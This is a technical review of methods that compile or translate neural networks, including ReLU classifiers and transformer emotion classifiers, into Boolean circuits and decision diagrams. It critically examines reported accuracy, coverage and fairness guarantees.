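Some applications need an ordinary neural network, for instance because a larger system has to train it further. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* therefore learns a circuit first and then builds a ReLU network from it. To learn the circuit, the program repeatedly looks for the few input bits that most affect the remaining errors, fits a short formula to those bits and adds it to the circuit with XOR.

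The translation replaces each gate with a few ReLUs. For two inputs, the formulas amount to:

```
NOT a     =  ReLU(1 − a)
a AND b   =  ReLU(a + b − 1)
a OR b    =  ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)
a XOR b   =  ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)
```

Anyone can check these by inserting 0s and 1s. The finished network has five layers after the input, and its builder knows which neurons form which gate.

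Under these formulas, the guarantee holds only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and the constants don't change. If a and b are both 0.6, the AND outputs 0.2, which is not a Boolean value. If further training changes the constant in the AND from −1 to −0.9, the output for a = 1 and b = 0 rises from 0 to 0.1, and the neurons no longer compute an AND. Later layers might hide or amplify the error. After fine-tuning, the circuit describes only the initial network.

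An exact translation also reproduces any mistakes in the circuit. In one artificial task, the answer depended on 8 of 15 input bits and the program had 1,000 examples. The compiled network was 99.3% accurate, compared with 72.7% for a ReLU network of the same size trained in the usual way. In another task, with 23 input bits and 4,000 examples, the compiled network was 60.7% accurate and usual training did better. The program estimates the effect of a bit from pairs of examples that differ only in that bit, and such pairs are rare when there are many bits.

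### The objection that this is a different network

All these methods produce a new network, so they don't explain an existing one. If a hospital wants to know why its classifier sends certain patients home, a readable circuit trained on the same patients doesn't explain those decisions, because it may behave differently even if it is similarly accurate. The two networks for 1s and 2s, for example, had similar accuracy but very different robustness.

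But the hospital may not need to understand the old classifier if it can replace it with the circuit. People usually want an explanation or a proof to trust the decisions they receive, and the circuit can provide these. Using the circuit directly also avoids a problem with the earlier conversions, where a proof about the circuit might not hold for the original network.

This reply is more convincing for some datasets than for others. On Adult, a Truth Table net with 1,475 gates was as accurate as a random forest, so replacing a conventional model with it would lose almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best of the logic networks above reaches 72.6%, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Few people would accept such a loss to get a proof, particularly since a million-gate circuit is no easier to read than the network it replaces. For language, the usual compromise is to fit a circuit to a pretrained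 model, which leaves most of the computation outside the circuit.

A logic network can also learn from an existing network instead of from the data alone, as in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). The logic networks in that paper learn their connections, their gates and the cut points that turn numbers into bits. Such a copy is more closely related to the original than a network trained separately, but as with the fitted circuits in the first section, proofs about the copy don't automatically apply to the original.

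## Small compiled networks working beside a large one

The logic gate networks of Kresse and colleagues replace an ordinary network entirely. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper that appeared in January 2026, Brassart and Simon propose keeping the ordinary network and adding small networks that a program can convert into decision diagrams. They propose this design after measuring how quickly whole networks become too large to compile.

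### How long a whole network takes

The test networks have one hidden layer, and every hidden neuron receives every input. The program turns each neuron into an OBDD with Chan and Darwiche's algorithm. The output neuron's diagram tests the hidden neurons, so the program replaces each test with that hidden neuron's diagram, leaving only tests of inputs.

| Size | Time with this many inputs and 10 hidden neurons | Time with this many hidden neurons and 15 inputs |
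|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 s | 0.80 s |
| 10 | 0.18 s | 3.39 s |
| 15 | 3.54 s | 18.4 s |
| 20 | 102.5 s | 115.3 s |
| 25 | 2,693 s | 956.8 s |

The time grows 26-fold between 20 and 25 inputs, a factor of 1.92 per added input. At this rate, 30 inputs would take about 20 hours, 35 inputs three weeks and 40 inputs a year and a half. These projections are rough because the last average comes from only ten runs. The worst-case bound that Brassart and Simon take from Tang and colleagues applies to a single neuron, so the measurements are a better guide to whole networks.

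Adding a hidden neuron increases compilation time less than adding an input does, but the effect grows with the number of neurons. Each added neuron multiplies the time by 1.33 between 5 and 10 neurons, and by 1.53 between 20 and 25. The extra time must go into the intermediate steps, where the diagrams test both inputs and hidden neurons. The finished diagram can't account for it, because an OBDD with 15 inputs never needs more than 4,349 nodes, however many neurons the network has.

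A truth table would be faster at these sizes. At 100,000 network runs per second, listing all 33.6 million rows for 25 inputs takes under six minutes, compared with 45 minutes for compilation. For 15 inputs it takes a third of a second, compared with 16 minutes for the network with 25 hidden neurons. A program can then turn the table into an OBDD by merging identical parts. Bertossi and León's housing network also took far longer to compile than a truth table would have, because its formulas grew as the program inserted them into one another. Compilation times therefore depend heavily on the method. But a truth table also doubles in size with each added input, and at 40 inputs it would take four months.

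### Taking the maximum

Brassart and Simon therefore compile only small networks, which they call approximation networks. These run beside a large network, and the final output is the maximum of all the outputs. When each output is 0 or 1, the maximum is an OR, so the answer is "yes" if any network outputs 1.

Suppose the large network is the three-input neuron from the earlier sections, which outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true. A small network beside it computes A AND B. When A and B are both 1, the small network makes the combined model answer "yes", whatever the large network outputs. The combined model answers "yes" to four of the eight inputs, and the small network determines two of those answers.

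The design assumes that most cases are easy and only a few need a complicated model. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) makes a similar assumption, but sends each input to a readable model first and uses the large model only if the readable one gives no prediction.

### Training the parts

The small networks can be trained before the large one, at the same time or separately. Brassart and Simon also compare two ways of training through the maximum. One adjusts all the parts after each example, and the other adjusts only the part with the largest output.

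Two training methods were tested on the Diabetes data, which have 8 features, using three small networks and one large one. Training the small networks first and adjusting all parts gave 73% accuracy, and the small networks covered 89% of the correct "yes" answers. When only the part with the largest output learned, accuracy was 70%, and the small networks covered 100% of the correct "yes" answers because the large network found none. On these data, one could therefore remove the large network and verify everything that remains, with accuracy about three percentage points lower than under the first method.

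A false "yes" from a small network is final, so the training penalizes it more heavily than a false "no". For a correct answer y and an output x between 0 and 1, the loss is:

```
loss = −[ p × (1 − y) × log(1 − x) + y × log(x) ]
```

The penalty p determines how certain a network must be before it answers "yes". If a share q of similar cases are truly "yes", the loss is smallest at x = q / (q + p(1 − q)). x exceeds 0.5 only if q is greater than p/(1 + p), which is two thirds for p = 2 and 96% for p = 25. In the Diabetes tests with p = 25, the combined model found only 2% of the "yes" cases.

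The program replaces the small networks' sigmoids with step functions before compiling, as Shi and colleagues did with their digit networks. Brassart and Simon accept that this can reduce precision, but they don't report how often the sigmoid and step versions agree.

### What the 94% counts

Besides the Adult income data, Brassart and Simon used three data sets. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants reoffend within two years, Diabetes records who develops the disease, and Titanic records who survived the sinking. The F1 score in the table combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of actual "yes" cases it identifies. The false "yes" rate is the share of actual "no" cases that receive a "yes". The combined models in the F1 and false "yes" columns have three small networks and p = 2, while the coverage figures come from models with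 p = 1.2.

| Data set | Binary inputs | F1: network alone, combined | False "yes" rate: network alone, combined | Correct "yes" answers covered: one small network, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 18 | 0.65, 0.65 | 29%, 35% | 75%, 87% |
| Diabetes | 29 | 0.73, 0.72 | 24%, 35% | 87%, 97% |
| Titanic | 16 | 0.80, 0.77 | 15%, 25% | 80%, 95% |
| Adult | 113 | 0.80, 0.78 | 22%, 34% | 94%, 97% |

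The F1 scores fall by at most 0.03, but the false "yes" rate rises by 6 to 12 percentage points. In return, the combined models find more of the actual "yes" cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Brassart and Simon give higher scores for ordinary networks, such as 0.85 for Titanic, and the loss would be larger if measured against those.

According to the paper's abstract, over 94% of decisions can be formally analyzed without sacrificing accuracy. That figure is a share of correct "yes" answers, not of all decisions. It comes from the Adult dataset, with one small network trained before the large one. The small network finds 83% of the actual "yes" cases and the combined model finds 88%, and 0.83/0.88 is 94%.

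The reported precision and recall imply that half of the test cases are "yes" cases. Of every 100 people in the Adult test, the combined model answers "yes" to about 57, of whom 44 are high earners. The other 43 get a "no", which no small network can decide, so the small networks cover at most 57% of all decisions. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) also measures coverage as a share of all inputs. Coverage of "yes" answers is hard to interpret without the error rate, because a small network that always answers "yes" would reach 100%.

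Brassart and Simon describe the small networks as very small, but they don't report the networks' sizes, diagram sizes or compilation times, and they don't check any property of the networks. The missing figures matter most for Adult, since a network with ten hidden neurons that reads all 113 inputs would be far too large for the compiler they measured. Limiting each small network to 20 of the inputs would reduce compilation time to minutes, but might reduce coverage.

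The other three data sets hardly need partial coverage. The large network uses the same binary inputs as the small ones, so a program could list its complete truth table, which would cover every decision, including each "no". At 100,000 runs per second, this would take less than a second for Titanic, three seconds for COMPAS and an hour and a half for Diabetes.

### A false "yes" is final

In the Diabetes test with 73% accuracy, the small networks misclassified about 27% of the people without diabetes as having it. The combined model misclassified 35% of them, so most of its false alarms came from the small networks, which are the parts that can be verified. Even a perfect large network could not correct these errors, so accuracy could not rise above about 87%.

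For some other models, Brassart and Simon's error measure can't be the share of "no" cases that wrongly get a "yes". For Adult, when all parts train together, the measure is 58%. The combined model repeats every false "yes" of its small network, yet it wrongly answers "yes" to only about 21% of the "no" cases. The measure may instead be the share of the small networks' "yes" answers that are wrong. For the Diabetes test, either reading means that about 27% of the people without diabetes wrongly get a "yes".

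Adding small networks can raise coverage, but each one can also add false "yes" answers. On COMPAS, increasing the number of small networks from one to three raised the error measure from 28% to 36%.

### When another part decides the changed input

Brassart and Simon argue that if a small network has a property such as fairness or robustness, the combined model also has it for every input to which the small network outputs "yes". They reason that the maximum of the networks' outputs is at least as large as each output. This proves that the combined model also outputs "yes" for that input. But fairness and robustness compare two inputs, so the small network's output for the second input also matters.

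If the small network answers "yes" to both, the guarantee also holds for the combined answer. Suppose C stands for gender in the example above. The small network, A AND B, ignores C, so anyone with A = 1 and B = 1 gets a "yes" whatever their gender. If flipping any two inputs can't change the small network's "yes", it can't change the combined "yes" either. A set of input values that guarantees the small network's "yes" also guarantees the combined one, although a smaller set might be enough.

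If changing the input turns the small network's answer into "no", the large network decides. For A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, flipping B changes the small network's answer, but the combined answer stays "yes" because A and NOT C are still true. The explanation that this person would have been refused if B were 0 is therefore correct for the small network but false for the combined model.

A fair small network also doesn't make the combined model fair to everyone. With A = 1 and B = 0, the small network answers "no" for both genders, so the large network decides, and its answer depends on C, as in the previous section. Kresse and colleagues' proofs for whole networks cover such pairs, at least for decisions made with enough confidence. Brassart and Simon note that the whole model would be fair if the small networks covered every "yes". They are right, but the large network would then never change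 an answer and could be left out.

They also suggest using OBDDs to check, by counting, whether different groups receive "yes" equally often. Equal rates in each network do not guarantee equal rates in the maximum of their outputs. Suppose there are two groups of four people, and the small and large networks each answer "yes" to two people in each group. If they choose the same two people in the first group and no one in common in the second, the combined rate is 50% in the first group and 100% in the second.

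Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove a related result for classifiers that make random choices. Their fairness condition limits how much two similar people's chances may differ. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points, and two colleges independently give one student a 10% chance of admission and a similar student a 20% chance. Each college meets the condition, but the students' chances of getting into at least one college are 19% and 36%, which differ by 17 points. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts alone cannot show whether the whole system is fair.

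### Covering "no" answers as well

The combined answer is "no" only if every part outputs "no", including the large network, so the compiled diagrams can't verify a "no". Brassart and Simon value the method's ability to flag unverified decisions for a person to review, but these include every "no". If "yes" means that a bank grants a loan, every refusal is unverified.

Other hybrid models can answer either "yes" or "no" without the large model. Ferry and colleagues describe one called Hybrid Rule-Set, which answers "yes" if a positive rule applies, "no" if only a negative rule applies, and otherwise uses the large model. Brassart and Simon plan something similar, in which a compiled network decides whether a specialized small network or the large one handles an input. They say preliminary results suggest similar coverage.

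Changed inputs are still a problem with routing. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for COMPAS whose first rule predicts that defendants aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. None of its rules covers a 29-year-old with no prior crimes, so a random forest classifies that defendant. A claim about how the prediction changes when the age drops from 30 to 29 therefore has to account for the forest as well as the rules.

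Coverage can also differ between groups of people. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested four methods for training hybrid models and found the largest differences when the readable part handled between 25% and 75% of cases. With Hybrid Rule-Set on COMPAS, the readable part generally handled a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups. Brassart and Simon's design covers only "yes" answers, so a group that receives fewer of them will tend to have fewer verifiable decisions. For two of the four methods, Jabbar Zare and colleagues limited the difference in coverage to five percentage points during training, which greatly reduced the differences on new cases and had little effect on accuracy.

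## Ordinary ReLU networks described in logic

Brassart and Simon replaced the sigmoids in their small networks with step functions before compiling them, and logic gate networks learn gates during training. In both cases, the designers made the hidden neurons Boolean. The hidden neurons of an ordinary ReLU network can output numbers other than 0 and 1. If the inputs are bits, the network's final yes-or-no output can still be described in Boolean logic, but the network itself may or may not contain Boolean parts.

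### From maxima and minima to OR and AND

In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2020) proved that any fully connected ReLU classifier is equivalent to a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are linear classifiers. A linear classifier is a yes/no test of whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold.

The proof writes the network's output with maxima and minima, which is possible because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. A maximum is at least 0 if any of its terms is, so it becomes an OR. A minimum is at least 0 only if all of its terms are, so it becomes an AND.

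For example, a network can compute XOR with two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), by outputting "yes" if h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0. This is the ReLU formula from the section on networks trained to convert without loss, with a cut-off of 0.5. Each hidden neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its sum.

| h₁ | h₂ | Output with these settings | Output is at least 0 if |
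|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 | never |
| off | on | 1.5 − 2(a + b) | a + b ≤ 0.75 |
| on | off | (a + b) − 0.5 | a + b ≥ 0.5 |
| on | on | 1.5 − (a + b) | a + b ≤ 1.5 |

The correct setting of h₁ is the one that gives the larger output, because its weight is positive, and the correct setting of h₂ is the one that gives the smaller output, because its weight is negative. The rule is therefore an OR over the settings of h₁, with an AND over the settings of h₂ inside each. When h₁ is off, one of the two tests always fails, so the rule reduces to (a + b ≥ 0.5) AND (a + b ≤ 1.5). For bits, the first test is a OR b and the second is NOT (a AND b), so the rule computes XOR.

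The equivalence also holds when the inputs are fractions, whereas most of the conversions in earlier sections cover only 0/1 inputs. If the inputs are bits, each linear classifier is a threshold function, so the methods for single neurons can turn it into gates or a decision diagram.

The number of on/off patterns doubles with each hidden neuron, so a single layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that the circuit needs only the patterns that occur at the decision boundary, where the answer changes. In the example, the boundary lies at a + b = 0.5, where only h₁ is on, and at a + b = 1.5, where both neurons are on. Since h₁ is on in both cases, the circuit doesn't need the first two rows of the table.

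This can make the circuit much smaller. Snyder and Vishwanath trained a network with nine hidden layers on three increasingly difficult sets of points in a plane. Only 2 of the network's 167 patterns occurred at the boundary for the easiest set, 6 of 622 for the next and 144 of 2,884 for the hardest. For the second set, the circuit was an OR of six linear classifiers. Snyder and Vishwanath contrast these six with about 700,000 network parameters, but their appendix lists only 1,743. The larger figure matches the network's VC dimension, a measure of how complicated its classifications could be.

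Snyder and Vishwanath searched for the patterns by running the network on a grid of inputs. A grid can miss a pattern that occurs only in a small region, so the circuit is certain to be exact only if the search finds every pattern at the boundary. A grid is impossible for 784-pixel images, so they added a layer of four to six linear neurons before the first hidden layer and searched over the added layer's outputs. This makes their digit networks less ordinary, because the later layers receive only four to six numbers about each image. Snyder and Vishwanath leave finding the boundary patterns efficiently from the weights as an open problem.

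### Reading and repairing a digit network

The digit networks had to output "no" for the digits 0 to 4 and "yes" for 5 to 9. Snyder and Vishwanath interpreted each classifier inside a circuit by checking which digits it accepted. The training labels distinguished only the two groups, but the circuits almost always contained classifiers that picked out individual digits.

The steps could be roundabout. One circuit, from a network with 93% test accuracy, included a classifier that separated the two groups well but rejected many 7s. The circuit used OR to combine this classifier with one that accepted both 7s and 0s. It then used AND with a third classifier, which rejected the digits 0 to 3, to remove the unwanted 0s.

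Another network, trained on only 1,000 images, classified all of them correctly but only 78% of the test images. One classifier in its circuit had trouble with 4s, and a second was meant to reject them. Together they rejected every 4 in the training data but accepted 45% of the 4s in the test data. Snyder and Vishwanath trained a new network on 250 of the 1,000 training images to tell 4s from the digits 5 to 9, and replaced the second classifier with it. The share of 4s wrongly accepted fell to 9%, and test accuracy rose to 83%.

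The repair shows that a circuit can help locate a fault, but this fault was smaller than the paper suggests. Snyder and Vishwanath attribute most of the 22-point gap between training and test accuracy to the 4s, but only about a tenth of the test images are 4s, so they account for four or five points. Joining the new network to the original with an AND might have helped as much, without any knowledge of the circuit, but the paper reports no such comparison.

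It is also unclear how typical these circuits are. Almost every training run gave a different circuit, and Snyder and Vishwanath chose which of their 21 runs to show mainly by whether the circuit fitted on a page. Each classifier in a circuit combines weights from several layers and is not a neuron of the network, and the circuit's structure does not resemble the network's.

### Counting the values of a hidden neuron

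In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) call a neuron Boolean representable if it takes at most two different values over all 0/1 inputs. The values needn't be 0 and 1, since any two values can be renamed "false" and "true". In the XOR network, h₂ is Boolean representable because it takes only the values 0 and 1, but h₁ is not, because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2.

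The researchers trained small ReLU networks on Boolean functions defined by generated formulas, using each function's complete truth table. A network succeeded only if it got every row right. They compared these networks with their own model, the stochastic Boolean circuit. Like a logic gate network, it consists of nodes that each have two inputs and one of 16 gates, but training adjusts the probabilities with which each node draws its inputs and its gate. In the table, a neuron counts as two-valued if every output is within 0.001 of one of two values.

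| Model | Average parameters | Functions learned completely | Two-valued neurons, first hidden layer | Two-valued neurons, all hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU networks | 368 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 20.9% |
| Medium ReLU networks | 683 | 99.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% |
| Large ReLU networks | 1,154 | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Stochastic Boolean circuit | not listed | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% follows from the design, because every draw from the model is a Boolean circuit. The 97.1% seems to describe the averaged version used in training. Fixing the most probable choices gives a circuit that may score differently. The training data contained every row, so the experiment doesn't test how well either kind of model handles new inputs.

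The low scores are weak evidence for Li and colleagues' argument that ReLU networks may be unable to reason, because even a neuron with random weights almost always fails the test. Li and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a random ReLU neuron with B inputs and no bias fails with probability at least 1 − (B + 2)/2ᴮ, or 98.8% for ten inputs. A network of step neurons scores 100% even before training.

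They also turned each neuron's output into a bit, using its output when all inputs are 0 as the cut-off, and checked whether the result matched a two-input gate. About half of the neurons matched one exactly, but the most common match by far was the gate that always outputs 1. This is partly due to the cut-off. A ReLU never outputs less than 0, so a neuron whose cut-off is 0 matches this gate whatever it outputs for other inputs. Neuron h₁ in the XOR network is an example.

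### Two networks with the same circuit

One can build ReLU networks in which every neuron is a gate. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) gives formulas for such neurons, including the AND formula that h₂ uses and ReLU(1 − a − b) for NOR, which is true if both inputs are 0. Combining these two gates gives a second network for XOR, whose output is "yes" if 0.5 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1) ≥ 0.

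| a | b | ReLU(a + b), first network only | ReLU(1 − a − b), second network only | ReLU(a + b − 1), both networks | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no |

The two networks give the same answer for every input, including fractions, and Snyder and Vishwanath's method reduces both to the same two tests, a + b ≥ 0.5 and a + b ≤ 1.5. But they compute the answer differently. The first network counts the 1s and makes a correction when there are two, while the second checks for the two cases in which the answer is "no". Disabling the neuron unique to each network makes the first always answer "no" and the second compute NOT (a AND b).

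An exact logical equivalent therefore specifies what a network outputs but may not show how the network computes it. This is enough to prove robustness or fairness, which concern only outputs, but not to predict what happens when someone removes a neuron or trains the network further.

Testing neurons one at a time can also miss gates that are spread over several neurons. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, by two of the researchers behind the two-value test, guarantees that small groups of neurons in its compiled networks act as gates, but not that every neuron has a meaning of its own. In the first XOR network, the two hidden neurons together form a gate, though only one of them passes the test. A low score therefore doesn't rule out such gates in a trained network.

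### Rules from thresholded neurons

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, use thresholds to turn hidden neurons into yes/no statements, which they call predicates. The user picks a layer, and for each neuron in it and each class the program looks for the threshold t with the highest purity:

```
purity(t) = share of the class's inputs with activation ≥ t
          + share of all other inputs with activation < t
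```

A neuron that separates the class perfectly scores 2, and one that always gives the same output scores 1. In the first XOR network, h₁ with a threshold of 1 scores 1 + ½ = 1.5 for the class "yes" because it reaches the threshold for both "yes" inputs and stays below it for one of the two "no" inputs.

The program keeps the best neurons for each class and records which predicates are true for each example of that class. It turns each distinct pattern into an AND clause and joins the clauses with OR. If the examples show the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101 for four predicates, the three clauses simplify to p₁ AND p₂ AND (p₃ OR p₄). Because some predicates are also true for other classes, a decision tree selects a shorter set of rules that separates the classes better.

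The last step is to explain each predicate in terms of the inputs. For tabular data, the explanation can be another decision tree, fitted to examples where the predicate is true and examples where it is false.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on an artificial XOR problem, two breast cancer data sets (MB-ER and MB-HIST) and a set of telescope signals (MAGIC).

| Data set | Accuracy of the rules | Agreement with the network | Clauses | Average clause length |
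|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| MB-ER | 92.8% | 92.7% | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| MB-HIST | 90.7% | 92.0% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| MAGIC | 84.6% | 90.8% | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The rules are short enough to read, and on MAGIC they are as accurate as the 392 clauses extracted by ECLAIRE, an older method that works layer by layer. On XOR, however, the competing method CGXPlain was more accurate (96.7%) with only 3.6 clauses.

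Geng and colleagues directly report how often their rules agree with the network, which many of the studies in earlier sections do not. The rules give a different answer from the network in 7% to 10% of cases, so a proof about the rules would not carry over to the network. The errors arise partly because thresholding discards how far a neuron is above or below its threshold, and partly because the patterns come only from examples.

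On larger networks, the rules became much longer. Using a slightly different way of selecting neurons, Geng and colleagues extracted rules from a digit-recognition network with four layers of 256 neurons. An image received a label only if it matched the rules of exactly one digit. The rules averaged about 1,640 clauses per digit and were 89.4% accurate on test images, compared with 97.6% for the network. When they also replaced the predicates with simple pixel comparisons, accuracy dropped to 83.4%.

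For ResNet-50, a large image classifier, Geng and colleagues used 15 predicates per class from the last layer before the output. The rules averaged 236 clauses per class and reached 71.3% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the network. To name the predicates, they hid parts of images to find the regions that made each predicate true, then looked at those regions. One simplified rule was that an image with tires, a truck body and a truck head shows a garbage truck. It matched 779 of 904 garbage truck images, but they do not report how many images of other vehicles it matched. The rule also doesn't explain how the network recognises a tire, because the layers that do so come before the predicates.

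## Text classifiers built on language models, converted into circuits

The rules that Geng and colleagues extracted from ResNet-50 leave out most of its layers. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues described a conversion that covers every layer. They converted two language models they had trained to recognise the emotion in a tweet. The better circuit for each model gives the same answer as the model on about 70% of test tweets.

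The models are two transformers, DistilGPT2, with six blocks and about 82 million parameters, and BERT-base, with twelve blocks and about 109 million. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. Each block updates these lists first through attention, in which each token takes in information from other tokens, and then through a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In BERT, a token can use the tokens on both sides, while in DistilGPT2 it can use only itself and earlier ones. The last layer uses a single extra token, added at the start of the text for BERT and at the end for DistilGPT2, to classify the text as one of four emotions.

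The tweets come from a benchmark that Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) introduced in *TweetEval*. They took a data set with eleven emotions, kept the tweets that had only one label, and used the four most common emotions: anger, joy, sadness and optimism. This left 3,257 tweets for training, 374 for validation and 1,421 for testing.

These models can in principle be converted into exact circuits. Li and colleagues convert the models to 8-bit floating-point numbers and build a multiplier for this format from 240 AND terms. The multiplier gives the correct product for all 64,516 pairs of finite numbers, and using it in BERT's attention changed none of the predictions on validation and test tweets. But giving most of BERT's parameters a multiplier each would take about 20 billion AND terms. Li and colleagues instead build a much smaller circuit that only approximates the model.

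### Turning attention into small tables

For attention, the network computes two more lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It scores token j for token i by multiplying i's query by j's key, number by number, and adding the products. Softmax, which logic gate networks also use to weight their candidate gates, then turns the scores into weights that set how much token i takes from each token. Each block of these models has twelve attention heads, and each head computes its own queries, keys and scores.

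Attention multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the text. In most other parts of a network, one factor of each product is a fixed weight, so a lookup table can store the result for every value of the other factor. *LEAF* (Cox, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains fast transformers for particle physics that use lookup tables for multiplications by fixed weights and ordinary arithmetic for the products of queries and keys.

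Li and colleagues make the queries and keys so short that a table can hold their products too. In their circuit, each token has a state and a lexical code instead of a list of real numbers. The state is one of a limited set of labels and can change from block to block. The lexical code depends only on the token itself and never changes. For each head, small tables translate the state into a query code of a few bits, and the state and lexical code into key codes. The circuit computes the score by adding a few whole numbers, which it looks up by the two tokens' codes and the key's position. If both codes have two bits, a table needs only 4 × 4 = 16 entries. The actual tables have a few hundred entries per head.

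The circuit also replaces the softmax weights with a yes/no choice, so a head either selects a token or ignores it. Li and colleagues tested two ways to make this choice. With order selection, a head selects every token whose score is close to the highest:

```
select token j if   score(i, j) ≥ highest score for i − margin
```

If three tokens have scores of 7, 6 and 2 and the margin is 1, the head selects the first two. Softmax would give the three tokens weights of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The circuit therefore loses little by ignoring the third token, but it also loses the information that the first token has almost three times the weight of the second.

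In rule selection, each head uses a learned rule instead of scores to select or reject a token based on the query code, the key code and the token's position. Li and colleagues turned the original model's attention weights into yes/no choices, then fit the rules to them. This makes every step before the final vote a logical rule. But a rule is applied to each token separately, without comparing it with the others, so it may select every token or none, whereas order selection always selects at least one.

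### Rules from an incomplete truth table

The circuit next checks yes/no facts about each head's selection, such as whether head 8 selects a token in a certain state, or whether head 0 selects at least two. Li and colleagues call these facts predicates. Together with the token's current state, the predicates determine its state in the next block.

For example, suppose three predicates record whether a token's heads select a sad word (p), a crying emoji (q) and the word "not" (r). The program must find a rule for when the token moves to a state S, and the training tweets contain six of the eight possible combinations of p, q and r.

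| p | q | r | Moves to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | never occurs |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | never occurs |

The two missing rows are don't-cares. Setting both to "yes" gives q OR (p AND NOT r), which is shorter than the rule from setting both to "no", (q AND NOT r) OR (p AND NOT r). The shorter rule sends a token to S whenever the token's heads select both a crying emoji and "not", although no training tweet supports this.

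The real tables have far more columns, and the same row can occur with different outputs because the predicates leave out details that affect the network's behaviour. The program therefore keeps only combinations of predicates that the data support beyond this noise, and it favours short rules. For the small code and score tables, which list every entry, it finds the shortest possible logic.

After the last block's attention, the circuit chooses an emotion by counting votes from the extra token's predicates. Each predicate has a whole number of votes for or against each emotion. For each emotion, the circuit adds the votes of all true predicates to a starting value, then picks the emotion with the highest total.

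### Replacing the network block by block

Li and colleagues compare their procedure to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until none of the originals remain. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, had used the same idea to compress BERT. They randomly replaced parts of the network with smaller neural parts during training and gradually made replacements more frequent. Li and colleagues instead replace the blocks with logic, in a fixed order from last to first.

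For each block, the program first determines which states its tokens need. It starts from the states that separate the four emotions at the output and works backwards, merging states that the circuit above treats almost identically. It then fits the block's tables and rules, along with the circuit above and the votes. Finally, it freezes all of this logic and retrains the remaining neural blocks to work with it. After each step, the result is a complete classifier, part network and part circuit. Once the first block is also logic, a table replaces the network's input layer, listing the initial state and codes for every token at every position.

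Li and colleagues convert each model using only the training tweets it classifies correctly (3,032 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT). They argue that a small circuit would waste capacity by learning the model's mistakes. To test this, they repeated the conversion with all 3,257 tweets and the model's own labels. Leaving out the mistakes improved agreement with the model on test tweets in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, and improved accuracy in three. But each comparison used only one random seed, and differences between seeds are typically about as large as these improvements.

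### How the errors of the blocks add up

A circuit that works well in place of one block can still fail in a stack, because the blocks below it may pass on states that were absent from its fitting data. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the total error. Let ε₀ be the probability that the first block's circuit gives the second block states other than the intended ones, counting only differences that the second block can detect. Define ε₁, ε₂ and so on in the same way for later blocks, assuming that each receives the intended states. For a model with L blocks, the last term, ε_L, is the probability that the vote is wrong even though it receives the intended predicates.

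Suppose that none of these errors occurs for a given tweet. The first block's output is then correct in every respect that matters to the second block, so the second block behaves as intended, and so does every later block up to the vote. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one error. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

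```
P(wrong answer) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ... + ε_L
```

The sum has seven terms for DistilGPT2 and thirteen for BERT. If every term were 2%, the DistilGPT2 circuit would be wrong on at most 14% of tweets and the BERT circuit on at most 26%. This bound holds even if the errors are not independent, but the tweets must come from the same distribution as those used to measure the errors.

The bound can easily be too loose to be useful, because one token in the wrong state can count as an error for the whole block. Barbieri and colleagues counted about 27 tokens per tweet with a tokenizer for a similar model. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ending in a wrong state that matters, a block would fail on 24% of tweets, and the sum for six blocks would exceed 100%. Li and colleagues don't report the individual errors, but their test results imply that these are substantial. The better DistilGPT2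 circuit is wrong on 33.5% of test tweets, and if its error on new tweets is similar, the seven terms must average at least 4.8%.

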